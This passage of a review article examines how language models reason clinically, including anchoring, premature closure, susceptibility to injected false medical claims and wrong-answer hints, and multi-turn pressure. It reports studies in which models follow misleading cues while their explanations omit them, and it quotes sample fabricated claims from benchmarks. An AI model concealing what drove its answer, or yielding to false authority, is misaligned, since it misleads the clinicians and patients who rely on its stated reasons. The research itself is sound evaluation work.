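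The model correctly took the green vomit as a sign of obstruction and considered several relevant causes. It initially ruled out duodenal atresia, which fits the case poorly because a complete blockage should have caused trouble well before three weeks. But it kept returning to the word "complete" in option B, gave too much weight to a twisted bowel, and repeated itself. It finally settled on A in its trace but gave B in its response.

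Moëll and colleagues call this error anchoring bias, relying too heavily on an early impression. They say the model fixed on duodenal atresia and ignored the baby's age and normal scans. That explanation fits the response better than the trace, which ended on the right option. A clinician who saw only the response might have delayed the baby's surgery, while one who also read the trace could have spotted the mismatch. The error occurred once in the 100 questions.

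Another error was easier to locate. A 68-year-old man with an irregular heartbeat had leg pain, and the model correctly concluded that a clot from his heart was cutting off the blood supply to his leg. It graded the severity and argued for restoring blood flow urgently. Most of this reasoning was sound, but the model then chose surgery to remove the clot, skipping the heparin that should be given first to stop the clot from growing.

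The analysis was small and had only one clinical reviewer, and its labels are not always reliable. For another of the seven cases, the paper lists the true cause as a blood clot in one table and as inflamed blood vessels in another. Moëll and colleagues also suggest that the errors are typical of current models, but ChatGPT-4o answered six of the same seven questions correctly.

The reasoning traces behind wrong answers averaged 8,118 characters, compared with 3,648 for right ones. Moëll and colleagues propose using length as a warning sign. Any particular cut-off would be unreliable, because there were only seven errors and harder questions are likely to produce longer traces.

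### Settling on a diagnosis too early

Premature closure means accepting a diagnosis before checking it properly. Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, report it across 21 models, from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. They took each model through 29 published cases in stages, asking for possible diagnoses first, then tests, a final diagnosis and treatment. Models did best on the final diagnosis but often failed more than 80% of the questions about possible diagnoses. Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle on a single answer when they should still be considering several.

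The scores don't establish premature closure. To pass a question, a model had to select every correct option and no incorrect ones. Suppose a question has ten options and a model judges each one correctly 85% of the time, independently. It will get all ten right 20% of the time (0.85¹⁰), so it will fail 80% of such questions. A model that includes too many diagnoses also fails, although that is the opposite of premature closure. Rao and colleagues inferred the error from the scores rather than from the models' reasoning. They also left optional reasoning settings off, and no physicians took the test for comparison.

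Their summary score, PrIME-LLM, needs some care as well. It plots a model's accuracy in five areas on a radar chart and measures the area inside, which works out as:

PrIME-LLM = (a₁a₂ + a₂a₃ + a₃a₄ + a₄a₅ + a₅a₁) ÷ 5

Here a₁ to a₅ are the five accuracies. The models' overall accuracy ranged from 0.81 to 0.90 and their PrIME-LLM scores from 0.64 to 0.78, but the two measures ranked the models almost identically. Multiplying accuracies together is much like squaring them, which spreads the scores out without adding information. The wider range therefore does little to support Rao and colleagues' claim that it reveals differences that accuracy hides.

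Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, because they recorded when models stopped looking for information. They wrote 20 difficult blood-cancer cases and made 32 models ask for each piece of information separately. Every case had three rounds, with more results available in each. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68.1% overall, and the average was 56.3%.

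Models requested about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the last, which contained the genetic results that often determine treatment. Some requested only one or two items before giving a diagnosis. Models that obtained more of the information were more accurate (correlation 0.69), although stronger models may be better at both requesting information and diagnosing.

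Braitsch and colleagues also report anchoring, but the label is doubtful. Of 307 diagnoses that were correct in the first round, 156 were no longer fully correct by the third. In most of these, the model still named the right disease, but the expected answer had become more specific. In one case, models correctly changed their diagnosis from a bone-marrow disorder to acute leukaemia as results came in, then lost marks for leaving out the exact subtype.

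Despite these problems, the reasoning scored well. For the 17 models with full traces, the average R-IDEA score was 8.2 out of 10, and 91% of the traces reached the threshold for high quality. The high scores may be partly due to generous marking. Claude Opus 4.6 scored the traces and ranked Claude Opus 4.5 first, and one of the researchers checked only 50 of the 1,008 traces.

The same judge found errors such as premature closure and anchoring in only 8.8% of traces. But it assessed each trace against the information the model had at that point. The list of errors also excluded incomplete investigations, missed findings and wrong diagnoses, which other parts of the study covered. A model could therefore skip an essential genetic test, reason coherently from the information it had, and get a high score for its reasoning.

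### Overconfidence and fixation

A script concordance test measures how new evidence changes a person's view. For example, a doctor suspects a clot in the lung and then learns that the patient has a swollen calf. The doctor rates how much this changes the likelihood of a clot, from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely).

Scorers compare the rating with those of a panel of experts, usually giving partial credit for less popular answers:

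credit = experts who chose that rating ÷ experts who chose the most popular rating

If six experts choose +1, three choose +2 and one chooses 0, then +1 earns full credit, +2 earns 0.5 and 0 earns about 0.17.

Jiang and colleagues describe a study in which McCoy and colleagues (2025) gave ten models 750 of these questions. Even the reasoning models scored much lower than they do on multiple-choice examinations. The models chose −2 and +2 too often and rarely chose 0, which McCoy and colleagues interpret as overconfidence. Jiang and colleagues suggest that training models to reason step by step may encourage them to commit too soon.

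The results could also reflect a different use of the scale, since a model's +2 might be equivalent to the panel's +1. This is a weaker explanation for the failure to choose 0, because treating an irrelevant finding as evidence is a real error. The models that changed their answers when Xu and colleagues added an irrelevant sentence to a question made a similar error.

*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) tests for the Einstellung effect, the fixation on familiar solutions that MedEinst measured with paired cases. Its 100 questions each contain a familiar pattern that points to the wrong answer. In one, a patient takes a blood thinner, which suggests bleeding in the brain, but the question also says the patient has no brain. In 53 of the questions, the model could choose to seek more information.

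Five physicians averaged 66%, while the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52% and OpenAI's o1 scored 48%. In a question about measuring blood pressure in a patient with an amputated limb, o1 suggested using a special forehead cuff, which doesn't exist. DeepSeek-R1's trace contained the same false claim, so a reader could have seen where its answer went wrong.

Kim and colleagues also asked each question 15 times, changing the patient's age by a few days, and treated the consistency of the answers as the model's confidence. They then calculated a Brier score, for which lower is better:

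Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one

A model that gives the same wrong answer all 15 times gets the worst possible score of 1 for that question. All the leading models were overconfident, and the smaller ones more so.

Kim and colleagues designed the questions to trap language models, so the scores show that models can fail this way but don't measure how often they would with ordinary patients. The questions were also hard for the physicians, most of whom got 20 of the 100 wrong. The models date from 2024 or January 2025, so current ones may do better.

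### Bias in reading cancer notes

In *Cognitive bias in LLM reasoning compromises interpretation of clinical oncology notes*, Kenaston, Ayub and colleagues (2025) looked for similar errors in real records. They asked GPT-4 to extract facts from the notes of 64 cancer patients. For the 24 with prostate cancer, they also asked it to interpret the notes and recommend care. Two annotators read all 1,422 chains of thought and marked the first faulty step in each.

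About one response in five contained an error, though the paper gives the overall rate as 23.1% in one place and 19.7% in another. Most were errors of reasoning rather than comprehension, and confirmation bias and anchoring were among the most common types. Clinicians gave lower ratings to recommendations that followed a reasoning error, and these recommendations departed from US treatment guidelines more often.

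Kenaston and colleagues suggest monitoring reasoning as an early warning of unsafe advice. But the annotators could see each recommendation, and a bad recommendation almost guarantees that some step before it was wrong. The link between reasoning errors and unsafe advice therefore doesn't show that reading the reasoning would reveal dangers a clinician couldn't spot in the recommendation alone.

Studies also define the biases differently. Diyasena and colleagues use confirmation bias in its usual sense of favouring evidence for a diagnosis one already holds. Kenaston and colleagues use it when a model fails to check that a piece of information suits the answer, which could be simple carelessness. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) cautions that models' errors can resemble human biases but come from statistical patterns in their training data.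 The labels are useful for describing what is wrong with an argument, but they don't explain why the model made the mistake.

Kenaston and colleagues had three models classify the errors in the first set of notes. Where the annotators had found an error, the models gave the same label only 25% to 35% of the time. Asking about each type of error separately raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate from 26% to 44% but made little difference for the other models.

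### Missing the items that matter most

An unweighted checklist can hide a dangerous omission. Suppose a rubric has 25 minor items worth 1 point each and 5 critical items worth 5 points each, such as telling a patient to go to hospital. A response that includes 23 minor items but misses four of the critical ones still meets 80% of the criteria (24 of 30). Its weighted score is 56% (28 of 50 points).

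Jiang and colleagues report that Ismail and colleagues (2026) tested models on five difficult scenarios written by clinicians. Each scenario had between 25 and 62 weighted criteria, for a total of 184. Models met 80% to 90% of the simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32.4% to 41.7% of the most critical ones. More than half of the critical criteria were not met by any of the models tested.

Five scenarios are too few to estimate how often this happens in practice, and the critical items may have been the hardest. Even so, a patient who should go to hospital gains little from a response that gets only the minor points right. Jiang and colleagues argue that missing a critical item should cap the total score.

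### Where a model did better than physicians

Brodeur and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1 models on cases from teaching materials and a Boston emergency department, and found much stronger performance. On 20 teaching cases, 78 of o1-preview's 80 responses got a perfect R-IDEA score, compared with 28 of 80 from senior physicians and 16 of 72 from trainees. On five cases about treatment decisions, o1-preview's median score was 89%, compared with 34% for physicians using conventional resources and 41% for physicians using GPT-4.

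The emergency department study used the records of 76 real patients. The o1 model and two senior physicians listed possible diagnoses at three stages, and two other physicians graded the lists without knowing who had written them. The table shows how often each list included the right diagnosis or one very close to it:

| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
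| Emergency physician's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to hospital | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The emergency lists are stronger evidence than the R-IDEA scores, because R-IDEA gives credit for written reasoning and an experienced doctor may consider an alternative without writing it down. The lists also came from unedited records rather than tidy teaching cases. The model's lead was largest at triage, when the least information was available.

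In the teaching cases, o1-preview included a median of 92% of the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss, which was not significantly more than GPT-4 or the physicians did. On six older diagnostic cases, its lead over physicians fell just short of statistical significance. The comparison covered only text, so it left out what doctors learn by seeing and hearing a patient.

### How both sets of results can hold

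Weaker models in some studies do not fully explain the difference. Versions of o1 outperformed physicians in Brodeur and colleagues' study, scored below them on Kim and colleagues' questions, and were among the models Rao and colleagues tested.

The choice of cases explains part of the difference. Kim and colleagues wrote questions in which the obvious answer was wrong, whereas the emergency patients were chosen at random. A model that relies on familiar patterns can do well with most patients and still fail on cases that don't fit those patterns.

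Results also depend on how answers are scored. In the emergency study, a list of diagnoses succeeded if it contained the right one, even alongside several wrong ones, whereas the same list would fail in Rao and colleagues' study. A low score does not mean that a model did worse than a doctor would have, since physicians scored only 34% on Brodeur and colleagues' treatment cases.

The most important difference for clinical use is who gathers the information. In the emergency study, staff had already questioned the patient, measured vital signs and written down what seemed relevant, and the model interpreted their notes well. In Braitsch and colleagues' study, the model had to decide what to ask for, and it often stopped asking too soon. Its reasoning could still score highly on R-IDEA because the scale measures the quality of the argument, not the search for evidence. Braitsch and colleagues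 compare these failures with those of inexperienced doctors, but they report no scores for doctors on the same cases, so it is unclear whether doctors would have asked for more.

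## Misleading hints and false context

In Brodeur and colleagues' emergency study, o1 worked from notes by staff who had examined the patient. But notes can be wrong, and clinicians often copy text from one progress note to the next. If a doctor writes "possible penicillin allergy" and the next three notes repeat it without "possible", a model that reads only the latest note can't tell that nobody confirmed the allergy.

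*Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) lists copied errors as one source of false context. False context can also come from documents a search tool retrieves or from the patient's own account. A user may also ask for something that makes no medical sense. *When Helpfulness Backfires* (2025) found that models don't reliably resist such requests, even when they have the information needed to spot the flaw.

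Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* (2026) describes a test that used real hospital discharge summaries, each with one fabricated recommendation added. One summary told patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to "drink cold milk to soothe the symptoms", and several models accepted this as ordinary advice. The researchers also used health myths from Reddit and 300 short cases written by physicians. (Accounts of the study's size differ. Mount Sinai gives nine models and more than a million prompts, while the University of Nebraska Medical Center gives 20 models and 3.4 million.)

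How a false claim was presented affected whether models accepted it. Dennstädt reports in *Medical False Statements* that models were more likely to accept false claims written in doctors' language than those written as social media posts. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* reports that an appeal to authority made models more likely to accept a claim, while most other kinds of faulty argument made them less likely to.

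That study counted how often models accepted a false statement. Other researchers add a false cue to a question, then check whether the model's answer changes and whether its explanation mentions the cue.

### Hints that name a wrong option

When Afolabi and colleagues gave three models hints that named the correct option, nearly all the answers were right. They also ran the same 100 questions with hints that named a wrong option. For example, in a question about a boy with silver hair, they told the models that the correct answer was B, leukocyte adhesion deficiency.

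| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the hinted option | 74% | 80% | 85% |
| Chose the right option | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Explanation mentioned the hint | 0% | 51% | 0% |

Wrong hints lowered accuracy by 65 to 74 points. Claude was the only model that mentioned these hints in its explanations, but it followed them about as often when it mentioned them (80.4%) as when it didn't (79.6%). It mentioned none of the 100 correct hints, possibly because a hint is worth mentioning only when it conflicts with the findings.

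The disclosure figures are probably too low, and Afolabi and colleagues describe them as lower bounds. They asked for explanations of only two to four sentences, which left little room to discuss the hint. They also detected disclosure with a list of phrases containing the word "hint", so an explanation that referred to "the answer given in the question" would not have counted.

The uptake figures may overstate how easily a mistaken remark would mislead these models, because a false finding in a medical record would not be labelled as a hint. A line that begins "Hint:" looks like help from the person asking, and Afolabi and colleagues accept that models trained to follow instructions might be expected to use it.

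### Seven kinds of hint

Ji, Guo and colleagues, in *MedOmni-45°* (2026), varied the hint. They used 1,804 multiple-choice questions, of which 500 came from MedMCQA. A language model wrote the rest from Chinese textbooks and licensing examinations, and medical annotators checked them. The researchers tested seven models with seven kinds of hint:

- a clinical guideline that supports an option
- a suggestion from the user
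- formatting that highlights an option
- information from a doubtful source
- structured data that implies the answer
- a scoring rule that favours an option
- a reference to the model's own earlier answer

Each hint came in two versions that pointed to different options, so every question had 14 hinted forms and one plain form. Young used similar hints outside medicine and worded the last kind as "In a previous conversation, you answered this exact question and selected", followed by an option.

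Models disclosed the structured-data and earlier-answer hints least often, in under 10% of cases on average. But the earlier-answer hint rarely changed the answer, and guideline hints had little effect on answers or disclosure.

The article is inconsistent about what it means by faithfulness. Its printed formula is a joint probability:

joint = (answers switched to the hinted option, with the hint mentioned) ÷ (all hinted questions)

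The caption of its results figure calls the score a conditional probability. That would be the usual disclosure rate, which divides by the switched answers alone. The two scores can rank models in opposite orders, as these invented counts show:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Hinted questions | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Switched to the hinted option | 400 | 100 |
| Switched and mentioned the hint | 200 | 80 |
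| Joint score | 20% | 8% |
| Conditional score | 50% | 80% |

Model A wins on the joint score only because it falls for more hints. A model that resisted every hint would score zero.

The published results fit the conditional version. QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, scored as high as 84% for faithfulness and was also better than average at resisting hints. Under the printed formula, a score of 84% would mean it had switched to the hinted option on at least 84% of questions. GPT-4o scored only 20% to 30%, although it resisted hints better than the open-weight models.

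Ji and colleagues combine faithfulness and resistance into a safety score and report a "universal trade-off" between safety and accuracy. Their evidence is a correlation of −0.53 across seven models. With so few models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.92 to 0.37, so the data are compatible with no trade-off. The models' accuracy ranged only from 78.2% to 82.8%, and four of the seven are Qwen models or derived from them. Another, o4-mini-high, had no faithfulness score because it often wrote no explicit reasoning.

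### False medical claims

The hints in MedOmni-45° mostly point to an option without giving a medical reason. Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *MedMisBench*, used false medical claims instead. They took 10,932 questions from five existing collections and had Gemini 3 Flash write a false claim in support of each wrong option. The claims are of five types:

| Type | What the claim does |
|---|---|
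| Relationship inversion | Reverses a direction or order, such as calling an agonist an antagonist |
| Threshold corruption | Changes a numerical cut-off, so that a normal result looks abnormal |
| Cue remapping | Reinterprets a real finding as support for the wrong option |
| Spurious anchoring | Adds or exaggerates an irrelevant detail |
| Exception poisoning | Invents a contraindication or an exception to standard care |

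Each claim is also presented either without a source, as something the patient believes, or as the word of an authority such as a guideline or a senior doctor.

The main test adds a single false claim to the question. The researchers measured its effect with the attack success rate:

attack success rate = questions right without the claim but wrong with it ÷ questions right without the claim

Across 11 configurations of seven models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, average accuracy fell from 71.1% to 38.0%, and the attack success rate was 51.5%. In most of these failures, the model chose the option that the claim supported, which happened on 45.4% of the questions the models had first answered correctly.

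Some answers would have changed even without a false claim. Linzmayer and Elhadad measured this using 444 questions that R1-14B, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, had answered correctly. When they asked the questions again with no cue, the model got 20.5% wrong, but only 5.2% of its answers were the option that the false claim would have supported. With the claim, that figure rose to 69.4%. Random variation therefore inflates the attack success rate, but it can't explain why so many answers moved to the targeted option.

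In another version of the test, the prompt contained a true statement for the right option and a false claim for every wrong one. Average accuracy was 70.5%, almost the same as with no added text. But 18.7% of the answers that had been right still became wrong, which was offset by other answers that the true statements helped correct.

Claims from patients misled the models far less often (18.5%) than unsourced claims (65.2%) or claims from an authority (69.5%). The high rate for authority claims conflicts with the MedOmni-45° result for guideline hints. The models and wording differed, so the small effect in MedOmni-45° offers little reassurance.

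Success rates also differed by type of claim, but the source of the claims may explain most of that difference. Exception poisoning succeeded 64.1% of the time and spurious anchoring only 20.9%, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that invented rules are the most dangerous kind of false context. However, the benchmark did not give each type the same mix of sources. In the 8,627 questions that Linzmayer and Elhadad later used, patients were the source of 21% of the exception-poisoning claims and 83% of the spurious-anchoring claims. If the source alone determined success, those mixes would give rates of about 58% for exception poisoning and 27% for spurious anchoring, not far from the actual figures.

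### Whether more reasoning protected the models

Zhou and colleagues tested four commercial models at two levels of reasoning. These are the attack success rates with a single false claim:

| Model | Less reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 39.6% | 36.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.6% | 39.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.7% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 37.5% | 54.0% |

Reasoning helped two of the models slightly but made Flash-Lite much easier to mislead, even though it raised Flash-Lite's accuracy on the original questions from 71.0% to 77.6%. Even if the newly correct answers were fragile, that would explain only part of the rise in how often Flash-Lite was misled. If it had kept all its earlier correct answers and then been misled on every new one, the rate would have risen only to about 43%.

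The Gemini models' results don't seem to be explained by another Gemini model having written the claims. When GPT-5.4 wrote the claims for a sample of 600 questions, the rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro was 63.0%, compared with 63.8% for the original claims.

### When following the claim is reasonable

One of the benchmark's authority claims is that "revised clinical guidelines have reduced the manic duration threshold to 5 days". The usual threshold for mania is a week, so the claim is false. But guidelines do change after a model's training ends, and hospitals connect models to search tools partly to keep up with such changes. A model that rejected every unfamiliar guideline would do well on this test but badly when a guideline really had changed.

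A panel of 14 clinicians, clinical students and researchers reviewed 89 of the questions with their claims. They judged that the original answer clearly remained correct in 84.3% of cases and that the claim was clearly false in 73.0%, so some of the reported failures are open to dispute.

The panel also reviewed one model response to each question. In 34 of the 89 cases (38.2%), the answer was wrong, relied on the false claim and could have caused serious harm. Among the claims that were clearly false, the share was 44.6%, so disputed questions don't account for the harm. The sample seems to have contained mostly failures, since at least 75 of the 89 answers were wrong, a much higher proportion than these models' attack success rates would suggest. The 38.2% figure is therefore not the rate for responses in general.

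### Fabricated evidence and bare assertions

Studies of hints and studies of false medical claims had used different questions and models, so their results were hard to compare. Linzmayer and Elhadad put both kinds of cue on the same questions. They took 8,627 MedMisBench questions and added one sentence after the answer options. In one version, the sentence was the benchmark's fabricated evidence for a wrong option. In another, it simply asserted that the same option was correct:

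| Source | Fabricated evidence | Bare assertion |
|---|---|---|
| None | Segment VIII of the liver drains through the left hepatic duct | The correct answer is D |
| Patient | The patient has read that only 10% of these tumours are unilateral | The patient states that the correct answer is A |
| Authority | New guidelines have cut the threshold for mania to five days | The clinical guideline states that the correct answer is B |

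The evidence examples are paraphrases, and each row comes from a different question. Two other versions supported the right option with true evidence or a true assertion, and a fifth added nothing.

They tested R1-14B, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, and GPT-5.4 at medium reasoning effort. The table shows how often each model chose the wrong option that the false cues supported:

| Model | No cue | Fabricated evidence | Bare assertion |
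|---|---|---|---|
| R1-14B | 12.0% | 62.8% | 73.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.1% | 42.6% | 62.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.2% | 21.5% | 48.6% |

Every model followed a false assertion more often than false evidence, and the gap was widest for GPT-5.4. Its accuracy was 78.1% with no cue, 65.3% with false evidence and 44.0% with a false assertion.

A claim with no support is more persuasive than one with a medical reason, probably because it names an option directly. The model doesn't have to work out which option the evidence supports, and it has no evidence to check against what it knows. On an examination question, "The correct answer is D" also looks like part of an answer key. Few medical records contain such a sentence, so the results with medical evidence are probably a better guide to the effect of errors in records. The results with unsupported claims are closer to what might happen when a colleague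 or another AI system gives a conclusion without reasons.

The wording of the rest of the prompt may also matter. Fabricated evidence had an attack success rate of 19.3% against GPT-5.4 here and 36.1% in Zhou and colleagues' study at the same reasoning level. The studies share about four fifths of their questions, so the difference probably comes mostly from how the task was presented.

As in the original benchmark, the models discounted claims from patients. An assertion made GPT-5.4 choose the wrong option 71 percentage points more often when it came from an authority and 53 points more often when it had no source, but only 4 points more often when it came from the patient. Discounting a patient's claim is sensible when the patient is wrong about how a disease behaves. These cues don't test whether models also discount what patients know best, such as when their symptoms started, which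 would be a problem.

The discount may not protect patients who use a chatbot themselves. In these prompts, someone else reports what "the patient" believes, but those patients would be the users, and a model may treat a user's suggestions quite differently. Each cue also appears only once, so the results don't show what happens when someone keeps insisting.

### What the trace and the response mention

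Linzmayer and Elhadad measured disclosure on the 1,153 questions whose evidence was an unsourced cue-remapping claim. GPT-4.1 judged whether each trace and response mentioned the false cue, and it agreed with a human annotator on 97 of 100 samples. OpenAI doesn't release GPT-5.4's traces, so GPT-4.1 judged only that model's responses.

The two open-weight models' traces usually mentioned the cue. Across models and cue types, only 2% to 19% of traces left it out. Responses left it out far more often, as in Young's tests outside medicine:

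| Model and cue | Responses that omit the cue | Omitting responses that followed it | Followed cues that the response mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-14B, evidence | 10% | 9% | 99% |
| R1-14B, assertion | 73% | 88% | 22% |
| gpt-oss-120b, evidence | 54% | 15% | 83% |
| gpt-oss-120b, assertion | 93% | 72% | 10% |
| GPT-5.4, evidence | 52% | 2% | 95% |
| GPT-5.4, assertion | 87% | 61% | 17% |

The last column is an estimate from the study's published rates and counts. It is close to the usual disclosure rate but includes a few answers the model would have given anyway.

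GPT-5.4 almost always ignored the fabricated evidence when its response didn't mention it, but it followed the assertion in 61% of the cases where the response didn't mention it. Someone who reads only the response doesn't know which kind of cue was in the input, so they can't assume that the model ignored a cue just because the response doesn't mention one.

The high disclosure rates for evidence need a caveat because the judge applied a looser rule to evidence than to assertions. An assertion counted as mentioned only if the text referred to the suggestion, for example with "we are told the answer is D". Evidence counted if the text repeated the claim, even if it presented the claim as the model's own knowledge. For example, a response might explain that segment VIII drains through the left hepatic duct without adding that this came from the prompt. The study would count that as disclosure,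 even though a patient would see only a confidently stated medical fact. The judge recorded whether the text attributed the claim to the input, but the published rates combine both cases.

### Where in the trace the cue takes effect

Some traces reach the false answer without ever mentioning the cue. Linzmayer and Elhadad used a method called transplant resampling to find out where in such a trace the cue's influence builds up:

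1. Take a trace that the model wrote with the cue in the prompt, and cut it after a certain number of sentences.
2. Attach the part before the cut to the same question without the cue.
3. Have the model continue from there to an answer, 30 times.
4. Count how many of the 30 answers are the false one.
5. Repeat with cuts every four sentences along the trace.

The model isn't shown the cue in these continuations, so if it gives the false answer more often than it would with no trace, the sentences it received must have caused the increase. In the earlier tests that damaged a chain, solving the question again could mask a model's dependence on the chain. Here, solving it again would tend to lead the model away from the false answer, so the test is more likely to understate the sentences' influence than to overstate it.

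Suppose a trace has 80 sentences. If 3 of the 30 continuations give the false answer after sentence 8, and 15 do after sentence 28, the influence reaches one half at 28/80, or 35% of the way through.

That was the median for fabricated evidence; for bare assertions, it was 0.72. The average probability of the false answer over the whole trace was also higher for evidence (median 0.56, compared with 0.24). Linzmayer and Elhadad suggest that evidence shapes the reasoning from early on, while an assertion has its effect near the conclusion. If so, a trace written after an assertion may contain a lot of sound reasoning before it switches to the wrong option, and a careful reader might notice that the conclusion doesn't follow.

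The study analysed only 40 traces, 20 for each kind of cue, all from R1-14B. The researchers chose questions where the cue clearly raised the chance of the false answer, and traces that never mentioned the cue. Only about 12% of the traces in which R1-14B followed a cue didn't mention it, so the typical trace may work differently.

The study also did not include a comparison with traces written without a cue. Many traces may lean towards their final answer only near the end, because that is where the model compares the options. The late rise for assertions could therefore be normal behaviour rather than an effect of the cue. To check, researchers could run the same procedure on traces that reached the same wrong answers without a cue.

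Linzmayer and Elhadad ran a reverse test on 40 silent traces in which the model had resisted the cue. They attached the opening sentences of each trace to the question, with the cue still in it, and measured the probability of the false answer. It fell to one half at a median of 29% of the way through the trace for evidence and 55% for assertions. The order is the same as before, but this test also lacked ordinary traces for comparison.

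### Whether silence proves unfaithfulness

A response that follows a hint without mentioning it omits something that affected the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* suggests that such explanations may just be incomplete, and tests this idea on general-knowledge questions with three kinds of hint: a professor's opinion, an answer key in the metadata, and black squares marking an option.

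When three small models switched to the hinted option, at least 80% of their chains of thought did not mention the hint. The researchers replaced these chains with three dots, left the hint in place, and asked for the answer again. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many of the tests, and in up to 60% in one. Some of the chains that did not mention the hint were therefore affecting the answer.

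The researchers also sampled 128 chains per question to see whether models would mention the hint if they had more chances. If n of the chains follow the hint and c of those mention it, the probability that at least one of k chains mentions it is:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k chains from n. With the professor hint, Gemma-3-4B scored close to 0.9 when k was 16. According to the study, the rise suggests that single chains are incomplete.

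The score rises with k whenever a model mentions the hint at all. If each chain has a 10% chance of mentioning it, the chance that at least one of 16 does is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81%. The researchers reply that the score barely rose for the small models with the metadata and black-square hints, so the kind of hint seems to determine whether a model can mention it. That is a fair point about the hints, but it doesn't help a patient, who normally sees only one response.

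The better evidence comes from causal mediation analysis, which separates a hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the chain:

direct effect = P(hinted answer | question with hint, original chain) − P(hinted answer | plain question, original chain)

indirect effect = P(hinted answer | plain question, chain written with hint) − P(hinted answer | plain question, original chain)

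Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 0.10 with the plain question and its original chain. Adding the hint but keeping that chain raises the probability to 0.40, so the direct effect is 0.30. Using the plain question with the chain the model wrote after seeing the hint gives 0.35, so the indirect effect is 0.25. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the chains didn't mention the hint.

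This agrees with the transplant results in medicine. Chains of thought that don't mention a cue can still carry its influence to the answer, so they are not always irrelevant to the answer or written to justify a choice already made. But when they pass on a bias without naming it, they can mislead a reader about where the answer came from.

In the case of the boy with silver hair, suppose a model follows the hint to option B and explains that repeated bacterial infections suggest leukocyte adhesion deficiency. The infections do fit that diagnosis and may have influenced the model, so omitting the hint doesn't prove that the stated reason is false. Now suppose the suggestion came from an old referral letter instead. A doctor who knew this could check the letter and re-examine the boy, but the explanation mentions only the infections and gives no reason to do either.

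## Pressure and unreliable accounts over a conversation

Everything in a conversation becomes input for the next reply, including the model's own earlier answers. If a parent of the silver-haired boy asks whether he might have leukocyte adhesion deficiency and the model replies that this is possible, then when the parent asks about treatment, the input includes the model's own statement that the wrong diagnosis is possible. A false statement about the boy's symptoms would also stay in the input. Tests that add one hint to a single question don't measure how these earlier statements affect later replies.

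Small risks of error also add up over several turns. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) turned multiple-choice questions into conversations. The model first chose between the right answer and one wrong option, and each later turn offered it another wrong option. A model with a 10% chance of error at each of three choices would end with the right answer only 73% of the time (0.9³). On MedQA, 14 of 17 models did worse this way than when they saw all the options at once, and the average loss was 16.4 points.

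### Challenging an answer the model has already given

Manczak, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities*, let five models answer 1,273 MedQA questions and then sent a follow-up message. Some messages asked the model to check its work. Others reported that somebody, such as a senior clinician, favoured a wrong option. A third kind added a passage of medical text that supported another answer or cast doubt on the right one. The researchers also tested wrong suggestions in the first message. The table shows average accuracy (%):

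| Model | Original question | Suggestion in first message | Follow-up: check your work | Follow-up: wrong suggestion | Follow-up: added text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.2 | 89.3 | 84.6 | 48.6 | 45.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.5 | 92.1 | 92.0 | 89.5 | 61.7 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 90.5 | 89.6 | 89.9 | 87.0 | 50.1 |
| MedGemma 27B | 84.7 | 78.8 | 84.4 | 69.1 | 56.9 |
| MedGemma 4B | 64.2 | 53.1 | 64.1 | 54.2 | 40.0 |

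The lowest accuracy was 13.5%, for Claude Sonnet 4 after the user presented a passage they claimed to have looked up. Claude's accuracy also fell after some neutral requests. It dropped to 69.6% when the message only asked it to remove unsupported assumptions, while no other model lost more than about 3 points.

Manczak and colleagues conclude that models resist misleading input much better in the first message than in later ones. For wrong suggestions, this is clearly true of Claude and MedGemma 27B, but the GPT models changed little in either position, and MedGemma 4B did about equally badly in both. The text added in later messages did the most damage, but the researchers never tested it in the first message, so its timing may not matter. In Zhou and colleagues' study, a false claim inside a single question also roughly halved accuracy.

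The researchers then sent some models two or three misleading messages in a row. In 85% of combinations, the loss was smaller than it would have been if every question lost to any one message alone had also been lost to the combination. Still, most models did worse after a senior clinician's opinion followed by a "retrieved" passage. The suggested option was also random, so successive messages may have supported different wrong answers and partly cancelled each other out.

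Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, compared timing more cleanly by putting the same false claim either in the first message or after a correct answer. Across 1.2 million trials, five open-weight models accepted the claim 2.53% of the time when it was in the first message and 6.99% of the time when it followed a correct answer. The second rate covers only questions that the model had just answered correctly. This selection should lower the rate, so it can't explain the increase. However, Ping and colleagues note that the earlier SycEval study found the opposite pattern on questions from the same collection.

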